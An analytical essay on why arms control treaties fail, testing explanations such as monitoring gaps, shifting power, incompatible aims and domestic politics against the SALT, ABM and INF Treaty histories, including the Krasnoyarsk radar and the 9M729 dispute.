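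Suppose the two sides dispute a territory worth 1 a year, or 10 in all when δ is 0.9. They are evenly matched today, and fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 3, so it can expect 2 from a war now (half of 10, less 3). Next year its rival's chance of winning will rise to 60%. The rival will then demand 90% of the territory's value every year, because the declining state would accept that rather than fight. Even if the rival gives up the whole territory this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to the declining state, so it attacks. If the rival's chance of winning rose only to 55%, peace could be worth as much as 2.35, and there would be no war.

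A permanent split that gave the declining state 30% would be worth 3 to it and 7 to its rival, more than either could expect from a war. But next year the rival could get 90% instead of 70%, and nobody could stop it from asking for it. Better inspection would not change this, because the two sides already agree about the facts.

Fearon writes about war, but the same problem applies to arms treaties. Equal limits on two rivals may suit both when they sign. Later, one may develop a better weapon, recover from an economic crisis, or face a third country arming outside the treaty. It then has a reason to leave even if the other side has fully complied. A withdrawal clause makes leaving lawful, but even without one, no government could promise that its successors would want to stay.

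The parallel with Fearon's model is limited. In the model, both states see the shift in power coming, so the bargain fails at the start, whereas many arms treaties worked for years before they ended. The parties to those treaties either did not foresee the shift or thought the treaty was worth having in the meantime. If they did foresee it, they might choose a fixed term, after which they can bargain again.

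Kühn (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is (Almost) Dead*, applies this reasoning to Washington and Moscow. Economic decline forced the Soviet Union to cooperate in the late 1980s, and arms control offered a way to relieve some of the pressure. Russia's weakness then allowed the United States to get most of what it wanted in European security, including a larger NATO. Russia came to regard the arrangements as unequal, called for renegotiation and increasingly failed to comply. The United States turned its attention to terrorism after 2001 and later to China. The shift in power explains only part of the decline, since Kühn gives several other causes, including Russia's failure to accept the loss of its empire and both sides' habit of tying one dispute to another.

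The best reply comes from Fearon himself, who argues that a rising state may be able to limit its new strength, or transfer some of it, to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack. An arms treaty can do this, but only if it covers the weapon behind the shift in power and the country building it, so a treaty between Washington and Moscow cannot stop China from arming.

The idea of a commitment problem can also be used too freely, because any broken agreement looks like one afterwards. Powell (2006) warns that the term could become a catch-all label unless a few general mechanisms explain many cases, and shows that the three kinds of commitment problem Fearon describes share one mechanism. For treaties, the argument explains a state's exit only if the change in power was visible beforehand and altered that state's interests.

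### When rivals want incompatible things

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, was more pessimistic. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that the hostility that makes enemies arm also prevents them from reaching a useful agreement, though they would gain a great deal from one. Friendly countries can easily agree to limit their weapons but gain little by it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, cites Gray's remark that arms control "works best when needed least" and notes that the United States does not need a treaty with Britain or France.

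Trachtenberg, who was Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Policy in the first Trump administration, applies the argument to Russia and China. In his view, the United States uses arms control to preserve a stable international order, while Moscow and Beijing want to overturn that order and are building up their forces to do so. They would therefore accept limits only if they could exploit or evade them. On this view, more openness about weapons would not help, because the disagreement is over political aims. He supports talks but not negotiations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where he is vice president, likewise calls it a fallacy that the arms control process by itself improves political relations.

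Some of the history supports Gray. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that Washington and Moscow reached agreements fairly easily once their ideological conflict had ended. It attributes the end of that "golden age" partly to the long decline in their relations.

However, countries have also reached agreements while they were still rivals. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty during a tense period and SALT I during a thaw. Cheating did not always end cooperation either. The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the treaty survived until 2002. The two governments also signed the INF Treaty and began negotiating START I before they settled the dispute over the radar in 1989.

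A defender of Gray could reply that the INF Treaty succeeded because the Soviet Union was ceasing to be an enemy, and that SALT I succeeded because it required so little. Together these replies amount to a weaker claim, that firm rivals sign modest treaties and make deep cuts only as their hostility fades. The US-Soviet agreements fit this claim fairly well. The Washington naval treaty fits less well, since it set ambitious limits for powers that already regarded one another as possible enemies. A proper test of the claim would have to measure hostility before the parties signed, because if a treaty's success counts as proof that they were no longer enemies, nothing could refute Gray.

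Trachtenberg also assumes that governments need compatible aims before they can agree. But Fearon's two states want the same territory, and both would still gain from dividing it peacefully. Egel and Vaynman similarly argue that rivals can negotiate without trust if each believes the other sees some benefit in an agreement, although they add that shared benefits do not guarantee an agreement. Russia could want a different world order and still prefer not to pay for an unlimited arms race.

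That preference varies with circumstances. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the details of verification matter only once both sides are open to a deal. Today's leaders are not, because they see little danger in having no agreement. Their predecessors recognized the danger only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each side also fears that looking eager will lead the other to demand more. Russian officials, for example, may want to save arms control as a bargaining chip for negotiations over Ukraine. This explains the present deadlock without assuming, as Trachtenberg does, that agreement is impossible while the rivalry lasts.

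### Political change at home

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that doubts about the other side's leaders probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreement on the INF Treaty. When senior officials briefed President Ronald Reagan on the treaty's unsettled points on 10 September 1987, with verification the foremost, they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to accept limits. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had noted that Reagan was losing popularity, that the Iran–Contra scandal was hurting him, and that his party had done badly in the midterm elections.

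Vaynman starts from what one government believes about another. If Washington is 90% sure that Moscow would cheat, a treaty is not worth the trouble. A new Soviet leader might reduce that to 60%. Washington still expects cheating, but it now has a reasonable chance of a real bargain and may take the risk if inspectors can give early warning. Vaynman calls this "risking", and it produces treaties with intrusive inspection. Two states that trust each other may need no written agreement. If unrest or a change of leader makes one of them less predictable, the other may "hedge" by asking for a formal agreement with light reporting. In both cases, political volatility makes an agreement more likely, and the earlier relationship determines how closely the parties will monitor it.

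Vaynman has identified about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, using a broad definition that includes demilitarised zones and terms that a victor imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles. In the book's statistical chapter, she compares pairs of states and measures volatility in two ways, by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots or strikes. Some tests use logit models to estimate how a factor such as volatility changes the probability that two states reach an agreement. Others use generalised ordered logit models, which handle outcomes with several ordered levels, to study what type of agreement they reach.

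The book grew out of Vaynman's (2014) doctoral dissertation, also titled *Enemies in Agreement*, which tested the theory on agreements from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences on arms control, she found that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely. Their effect on monitoring depended on the previous relationship, as the theory predicts.

This is evidence against the idea that rivals have to wait for stable, friendly relations, but it does not show that political change is enough to produce an arms treaty, since governments change far more often than they sign one. A lost war or an economic crisis may also bring down a government and independently give the country a reason to stop an arms race. Statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the war or crisis from the effect of the change in government.

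The theory explains only why states sign agreements, but it extends easily to why they leave them. If a new leader can make a treaty possible, a new leader might also decide that an old treaty is no longer worth keeping. A sceptic could answer that good bargains survive changes of leader, so a new leader will end only a treaty that had already lost much of its value.

Vaynman's argument also complicates simple comparisons between treaties with and without inspections. If governments insist on intrusive inspection mainly when they expect cheating, the most closely inspected treaties will tend to be between the most suspicious partners. These treaties might end sooner than others even if inspection helped each of them last longer.

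### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different course of events before a treaty ends, and each would be in trouble if the record showed something else.

| Explanation | What should happen before a treaty ends | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring | One side suspects hidden cheating and cannot settle the question with the access it has | The side that leaves already had good evidence about compliance |
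| Weak enforcement | One side detects a violation, the response costs the violator little, and the violation continues | The violator returns to compliance under pressure, or a party leaves without alleging a serious violation |
| Shifting power | A new weapon, a recovery or a third rival makes the limits less attractive to one side, which then wants new terms or leaves | The balance of power and the outside threats have hardly changed since signing |
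| Incompatible aims | Political relations break down, and several agreements between the same rivals fail together, whatever their subject or verification | The parties keep observing demanding limits through years of open hostility |
| Domestic politics | A new leader or coalition reverses policy although the other side's conduct and the military balance are much as before | Governments of different parties reach the same decision for the same reasons |

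More than one of these explanations may apply to the same treaty. For example, reduced power may make a government resentful, and resentment may lead it to cheat. A treaty that lasts is also weak evidence against any of them if its limits were close to what the parties had planned anyway.

The reason a government gives for leaving is not reliable evidence either, because most governments would rather accuse the other side of cheating than admit that they no longer like the terms. A better test is whether the government would have stayed if the violation had stopped. If it complained about the limits before it discovered the violation, or turned down a workable offer to restore compliance, the violation was probably not its main reason for leaving.

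## SALT and the ABM Treaty: limits checked from space

The strategic arms agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the 1970s gave neither side the right to inspect the other's territory. The ABM Treaty still lasted thirty years, even though the Soviet Union violated it by building one of the largest radars in the world. That is longer than one would expect if treaties failed mainly because governments could not monitor each other well enough. SALT II is harder to interpret, because the US Senate never approved it and doubts about verification were part of the debate.

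### From the 1964 freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. It asked for extensive inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials did not really want inspections either, because they worried about what Soviet inspectors might learn from American re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere. They decided not to open the factories concerned, but also concluded that they could not judge Soviet compliance without similar visits to Soviet factories.

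SALT I, eight years later, was a similar freeze but without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Satellite photographs reliably showed launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

The balance of missiles had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, an objection that Coe and Vaynman mention only in a footnote. By 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had 1,618 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054. Satellites explain why Washington could drop its demand for inspections, but Moscow probably came to like the idea of a freeze because it now had more launchers.

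### What a satellite could count

SALT I limited offensive weapons through a five-year Interim Agreement. Neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles. Each could add missile tubes on submarines up to a ceiling, but beyond a certain number it had to retire an older launcher for each new one. In effect, these rules limited the United States to 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union to 2,358, not counting bombers.

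The negotiators limited missile silos and missile submarines because satellites could detect them. Silos can't be moved, and the submarines are too big to build unnoticed. But satellites can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and they can miss spare missiles stored in a warehouse. This left a large gap in the limits. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, so their arsenals could grow while the number of launchers stayed the same.

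SALT II narrowed the gap by relying on flight tests, which each side could also monitor from outside the other's territory. The parties agreed not to put more warheads on existing types of missile. They also agreed not to test new land-based missiles with more than 10 warheads, or new submarine-launched missiles with more than 14. The treaty still did not limit the total number of warheads.

Article V of the agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred each party from interfering with the other's sensors or hiding things from them. If one party built a roof over a silo, the other could object to the roof without proving what was underneath. But the article did not require changes to existing construction and overhaul practices, and navies already worked on submarines under cover. The American delegation stressed in a separate statement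 that the article mattered for submarines in dock.

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, think these provisions added little, since both countries would have used their satellites anyway and could keep up their usual concealment. That understates the value of the ban on interference, because without it a government could have blinded a satellite without breaking any arms agreement.

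Some of the agreement's worst ambiguities were unrelated to satellite inspection. The two sides could not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own and said it expected the Soviet Union to take it into account. When the Soviet Union later deployed a missile that was heavy by the American definition, critics in Washington called it cheating, although Moscow had never accepted that definition.

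### The Standing Consultative Commission

Questions of this kind went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty created and the Interim Agreement also used. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described its work at a secret Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in September 1979, later declassified as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and any number of advisers. By the time of the hearing, the commission had completed fifteen sessions. Much of its work was practical. In 1974, for example, the two governments agreed on procedures for dismantling surplus launchers and missile-defence equipment.

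The commission could discuss any ambiguous situation, and either side could volunteer information to reassure the other. It could not publish its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Buchheim thought this privacy made the exchanges more candid. He admitted it conflicted with the American preference for openness, though the administration told several congressional committees what the commission had agreed.

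One of its first disputes concerned new silos that the United States noticed at Soviet missile bases in 1973. Silos for missiles would have broken the freeze, but Soviet officials said these were underground control centres for launch crews. A photograph of a half-built silo could not settle the matter, so the Americans kept asking questions and watching the construction. By 1977 they had accepted the explanation and closed the case.

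This is how the system was supposed to work, but it did little to improve the agreement's reputation. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical study from the late 1970s, listed these silos first among alleged Soviet violations of the Interim Agreement.

### SALT II: unratified but mostly observed

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Congress had disliked the unequal limits in SALT I and insisted that later treaties set equal ones. The new treaty allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter soon withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration.

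The invasion ended the attempt at ratification, but the treaty may already have been lost. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* quotes two of its opponents, General Edward Rowny, who said that SALT II was "dead in the water" by late summer or early autumn, and Eugene Rostow, who claimed to have had it beaten by mid-August. Both had reason to exaggerate their success, but an earlier Senate vote supported their claims. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, and in 1977 senators had confirmed Paul Warnke as Carter's chief arms negotiator by only 58 votes to 40. Sceptics immediately pointed out that the same vote would defeat a treaty.

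Rostow belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that believed the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority. Between 1976 and the end of 1979 its leading members took part in 479 broadcasts, press conferences, debates and other public events. The opponents' most serious military argument was about large Soviet land-based missiles. Even under equal limits on launchers, these could carry far more warheads than American missiles, perhaps enough to destroy every American land-based missile in a first strike. Supporters answered that American submarines would survive and could retaliate. Inspectors could not have resolved this argument, because it was about what the treaty allowed.

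President Ronald Reagan thought SALT II "fatally flawed", but from 1982 his policy was to keep the two governments' mutual promise to observe it while talks on a new treaty continued. He announced the end of this policy in May 1986, and that November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by deploying another bomber armed with cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so the informal arrangement lasted longer than the treaty would have.

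Reagan gave Soviet violations as his reason. His administration accused Moscow of encrypting data from missile tests and developing a forbidden new missile, among other things. Koch and colleagues accept that the Soviet Union did not keep its side of the arrangement. But most of the response Reagan announced consisted of things he already wanted to do: continue modernising American nuclear forces and the Strategic Defense Initiative (his missile-defence research programme), and speed up work on an advanced cruise missile. The Defense Department favoured abandoning the SALT limits, and the State Department opposed it.

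Reagan had rejected the treaty's terms before his administration made these charges, and by 1986 the limits were constraining American plans. This suggests that strategy was the main reason the United States broke the limits. Still, Reagan had tolerated the treaty for several years, and the charges helped those in his government who wanted to abandon it. The charges probably affected when the United States broke the limits more than whether it would.

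### Did thin verification sink SALT II?

There is a good case that better inspection made treaties last. Satellites left many questions open, such as what a silo was for or whether a test had broken a rule. Suspicious people could build accusations on these questions, and because the consultative commission worked in private, the public heard the accusations but not the answers. In early 1979, the United States lost listening posts to the Iranian revolution that it had used to follow Soviet missile tests, just as the Senate was about to consider a treaty that depended on monitoring those tests. According to one history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the Senate debate focused on whether the administration could detect Soviet cheating.

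Doubts about verification could also have been decisive without being the main objection. Thirty-four senators could block the treaty, so if even a few opponents would have supported it with inspections, weak verification may have kept Carter from getting enough votes.

It is hard to know how many such senators there were. Some who raised concerns about verification also disliked the limits, so inspections might not have changed their votes. The Committee on the Present Danger was campaigning against Soviet power in general, and a few base visits probably would not have changed its position. Inspections were not a realistic option in 1979 anyway, because the Soviet Union had never accepted them for agreements of this kind.

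Poor evidence was only part of the reason for the distrust. Everard argues that the first Reagan administration played down the consultative commission and in several cases failed to use it to resolve disputes. A government that wants to settle an ambiguity can do so with fairly modest evidence, as the Americans had done with the silos, but the same evidence will alarm a government that expects cheating.

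Limited verification therefore probably made SALT II harder to ratify. It is a much weaker explanation for the US decision to stop observing the treaty's limits in 1986, because the Reagan administration's complaints went well beyond verification.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty relied on the same sensors and the same commission, and the United States did detect a serious violation of it. The treaty banned each side from defending its whole country against missiles. Each side could defend two areas, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each.

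A country could build interceptors and small radars in secret and deploy them fairly quickly. But a national defence would also need huge radars to track incoming warheads, and these took five to seven years to build, in full view of satellites. The negotiators therefore treated the construction of large radars as a sign that a country might be preparing a national defence. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could warn of an attack but would be less useful for directing a defence of the interior.

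In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar of this type under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings eventually stood about 82 metres high. Analysts estimated that work had begun in 1981 or 1982, so the United States had taken a year or more to notice it. The radar was easy to see by satellite once somebody looked, but Koch and colleagues think intelligence agencies had little reason to search that region closely.

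The delay was embarrassing but not dangerous. If the usual construction times applied, the radar was roughly three to six years from completion, and without interceptors it could not have defended against missiles. Monitoring had met the standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

When the Americans raised the matter in the consultative commission, the Soviet delegation said that the radar was for tracking objects in space and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. The first claim was hard to believe, because the antenna pointed towards the horizon. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms-control official, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. George Washington University has since published the note.

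Former Soviet officials later said that the radar was built to fill a gap in the country's early-warning network. The legal site was Norilsk, in the far north, where permafrost would have made construction difficult and expensive. The officials said that the leadership chose Krasnoyarsk knowing it would break the treaty, and expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat the violation as a technicality. Some Pentagon officials thought the radar was meant to direct a national missile defence, but the CIA concluded in 1986 that its main job was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the warning network.

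If the Soviet account is right, better detection would not have deterred the violation, because Moscow already expected to be caught. It misjudged the response, the problem Iklé had warned about. Inspectors would not have helped much either. They could not have found the radar sooner, and members of Congress who visited it in 1987 came away disagreeing with the administration about its purpose and whether it was a violation yet.

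The Soviet Union offered to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain, which Washington regarded as legal modernisations of older ones. It also offered to remove the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty, and in September 1988 it proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The United States kept insisting that the radar be dismantled. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. The Pentagon wanted to make the declaration, but the State Department objected, and the United States never made it.

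Construction of the radar stopped in October 1988. A year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said it had taken the political leadership four years to learn the truth. This is not credible, because in November 1987 he had signed a memorandum on how to handle the American accusation. By May 1990 workers had begun dismantling the radar.

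Koch and colleagues give much of the credit to six years of consistent American pressure. That pressure mattered, since a less stubborn government might have accepted one of the Soviet compromises. But the United States imposed no penalty specifically for the radar, and it signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. The Soviet Union gave way only after Mikhail Gorbachev decided he wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. Under a leader with other priorities, the dispute might have continued for another six years despite the same evidence and demands.

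### Why the United States left the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He used the language of the withdrawal clause, citing "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised American supreme interests, but did not include cheating among them. The State Department's last statement on compliance with the treaty, covering 1998, reported no activity by any Soviet successor state that raised a compliance question.

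The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. By the late 1990s many American officials and conservatives believed missile-defence technology was ready for serious testing, and worried about the smaller missile forces of what Washington called "rogue states", such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton had tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused. Bush did not think the treaty was worth keeping on its existing terms.

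Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, traces this decision back to the original negotiations. Some of President Richard Nixon's advisers wanted to ban missile defences permanently because they thought a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted the United States to have such defences. They believed American technology would eventually be superior, but Congress would not pay for a large system in the meantime. A treaty could hold the Soviet Union back while the United States continued its research.

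Laird and Packard's side therefore fought to keep the right to test missile defences. Both camps knew that a complete ban would be easier to verify, but these officials preferred a higher risk of Soviet cheating to losing their own options. Officials on their side also insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet negotiators considered unnecessary. Maurer sees the 2002 withdrawal as the fulfilment of this plan. That may make policy look more continuous than it was, since several presidents in between kept the treaty for their own reasons, but the plan does show that some of the officials who shaped the treaty never expected it to be permanent.

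The United States had also chosen not to leave the ABM Treaty earlier. In 1972 its delegation stated that it might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. They did not reach one in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. It also stayed after it found the radar at Krasnoyarsk, although the radar gave it a much better legal case for withdrawal than it had in 2001.

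The withdrawal best fits the shifting-power explanation, because new technology and the spread of missiles to more states had made the limits less attractive to the United States. Domestic politics also mattered. Presidents of both parties wanted to loosen the treaty, but when Russia refused, Clinton stayed in it and Bush withdrew. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake, and missile defence remained a grievance in later negotiations.

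## The INF Treaty: a violation found after inspections had ended

The last inspections under the INF Treaty took place in May 2001. American intelligence later concluded that within a few years Russia had secretly begun developing a missile that the treaty banned, and the treaty ended in 2019 in a dispute over it. This case gives the strongest support to the idea that treaties fail once inspections end. But the inspectors had looked for old missiles at old sites, so they might not have found a new one.

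### The demand for inspections anywhere

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 km. It could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States, and some of those members doubted that an American president would risk an attack on the United States to defend them. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to place 572 American missiles in five European countries, starting in 1983, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. The Soviet Union left the talks when the American missiles began to arrive, returned in March 1985 and accepted the idea in 1987.

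Mobile missiles can move at night and escape satellites, so the United States wanted inspectors on the ground. According to Coe and Vaynman, it proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites in the first round of talks. The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records from both sides, says the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting a similar proposal made in March 1987. That April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more thorough verification than the United States was ready for. By then, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

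Time reported that some American hard-liners had liked the demand because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Once Moscow seemed likely to agree, American agencies had to consider having Soviet inspectors in their own factories. A Pentagon official said the idea "drove our people up the wall". The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy wanted to keep inspectors away from secret intelligence equipment and nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. This transparency–security trade-off led the United States to reject its own idea. In August 1987 Reagan approved a much narrower proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*.

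The administration also argued on technical grounds that a secret missile force would be harder to maintain. In July the Soviet Union had agreed to give up these missiles worldwide, not just in Europe, so it would have no legal factories or launch sites for them. Conservatives were not persuaded, and one analyst at the Heritage Foundation complained that the new arrangements could not guarantee that the Soviets wouldn't cheat.

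Paul Nitze conceded in a speech a week after the signing that only inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling out hidden missiles, and that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) reproduces the speech. Nitze thought hidden missiles would be of little use anyway, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing.

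This was well suited to the main worry of the time, that Moscow might keep some of its old SS-20s in a warehouse, but less suited to the possibility that it might develop a new missile and test it openly while pretending it was something else.

### Thirteen years of inspection

The treaty required each side to list its missiles and launchers and the places where it kept them. Inspectors visited every declared site within 90 days to check the lists, then watched the owners destroy the missiles. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the totals:

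| | United States | Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Sites declared | 31 | 133 |
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| Inspections of the other side | 851 | 540 |

The last missiles were gone by May 1991, and for ten more years inspectors checked that none had come back. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year in the first three years, 15 a year in the next five and 10 a year in the last five, or 185 in all. According to a Soviet inspector's account on the Federation of American Scientists website, a team had up to 24 hours after arriving in the country to name the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours.

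Up to 30 American inspectors also constantly monitored a plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where the United States had made its Pershing II missile. Because a plant might still produce missiles that the treaty allowed, the Americans designed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

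The ban had no end date, but inspections ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, as the treaty provided. Neither government treated this as a failure. Russia's foreign ministry spoke of the treaty's "successful implementation", as Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) reported. After the inspections ended, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other sensors. The Special Verification Commission could still meet whenever either side asked, but it did not meet between 2000 and 2016.

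### The 9M729

Most of the dates in the following table come from the Congressional Research Service, which drew on official statements and press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret work on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile |
| 2008 | Flight tests begin at Kapustin Yar in western Russia, and the United States notices them |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress about its concerns |
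| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | They brief the NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation, and Obama writes to Putin |
| September 2014 | The two governments hold a meeting devoted to the treaty |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission meets, without result |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
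| December 2017 | The commission meets again; Washington announces economic measures and starts research on a missile of its own |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump says that the United States will leave the treaty |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice, and both sides suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |
| August 2025 | Russia ends its declared moratorium on deploying such missiles |

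The United States saw the tests from the beginning but took years to understand them. The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so either side could have the same missile on a ship or an aircraft. It could even test a naval missile on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had exploited this rule. It flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, as it might have done with a legal short-range weapon. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

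Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side of the dispute under Obama, told Congress that the United States knew about a cruise missile in 2008 but learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched. The administration still concluded by late 2011 that Russia was breaking the treaty, about five years before Russia deployed the missile. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". By the standard of military significance, American monitoring had worked.

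Russia at first refused to acknowledge that the missile existed and complained that the United States offered no evidence. By 2017 the United States said it had given Russia the names of the companies involved, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of the tests. That November Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said its range was too short to violate the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had launched it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km.

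It was hard to prove him wrong in public. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. A single flight seldom shows this, because the missile can turn, change altitude or stop early. The Carnegie Moscow Center points out that the treaty never had a detailed procedure for determining the range.

Russia made accusations of its own. It said that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile and that the target missiles in American missile-defence tests were banned weapons. Its main complaint was about Aegis Ashore, a missile-defence site in Romania that became operational in May 2016. The site's Mk-41 launchers are closely related to those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from American warships. The United States answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to launch a Tomahawk, and that nobody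 had ever test-fired one from it.

The Americans had the better case under the treaty's wording, because the treaty covered launchers for ground-launched missiles and the Tomahawk was a naval missile. But Russia could not see software from outside, and the treaty did not require the two kinds of launcher to look different. Russia was therefore complaining about a real gap in verification, even if it also found the complaint convenient.

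The two sides met for the last time in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans replied that they could not judge a missile's range by looking at it, and that Russia had to destroy the missile and its launchers. Eight days later Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away. Russia said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than a similar legal missile because it carried a bigger warhead and guidance system.

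After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first. The United States gave this pledge little weight because it believed that several Russian battalions already had the 9M729. In August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American moves to place similar missiles in Europe and Asia.

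### Why the two sides gave up on the treaty

Russian discontent with the treaty began before the American accusation. The Soviet military had supported the treaty, but many of its members criticised Gorbachev's decision to give up 239 new SS-23 missiles, which Moscow said could fly only 400 km. In 2007 Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year, Putin threatened to leave over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Russia also proposed opening the treaty to every country with missiles of the kind it banned. The United States supported the proposal, but no other country accepted it.

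NATO's expansion and its precise conventional weapons gave Russia another reason to want the missile. Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, said in 2014 that missiles aimed at cities in Poland, Romania and the Baltic states would "cool the heads" of their leaders.

This fits the shifting-power explanation, since other countries were acquiring weapons that the treaty barred Russia from having. It does not explain why Russia cheated when it could have withdrawn lawfully. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia wanted to delay an American response until it had finished the missile, or hoped that the United States would leave first. Either way, secrecy was useful for a time. This gives the monitoring view some support, because a government that expected its rival to recognise the very first test would have had less to gain by staying in the treaty.

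The American decision to leave is harder to explain, because the violation had hardly changed between December 2017 and October 2018. In December 2017, the Trump administration called the treaty a pillar of international security and promised to drop its new missile research and economic measures if Russia returned to compliance. Ten months later, Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing Russia's violation and the growing force of intermediate-range missiles in China, which had never been a party to the treaty.

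Land-based missiles, perhaps in Japan or the Philippines, would give American planners another option against China, because US air bases in Asia were vulnerable to attack and American ships had many other missions. Critics replied that ships and aircraft could already cover the same targets legally, and that Asian allies might refuse to host the missiles. Russia's return to compliance would not have addressed China, so by citing China as a reason to withdraw, Trump suggested that Russian compliance might no longer be enough to keep the United States in the treaty.

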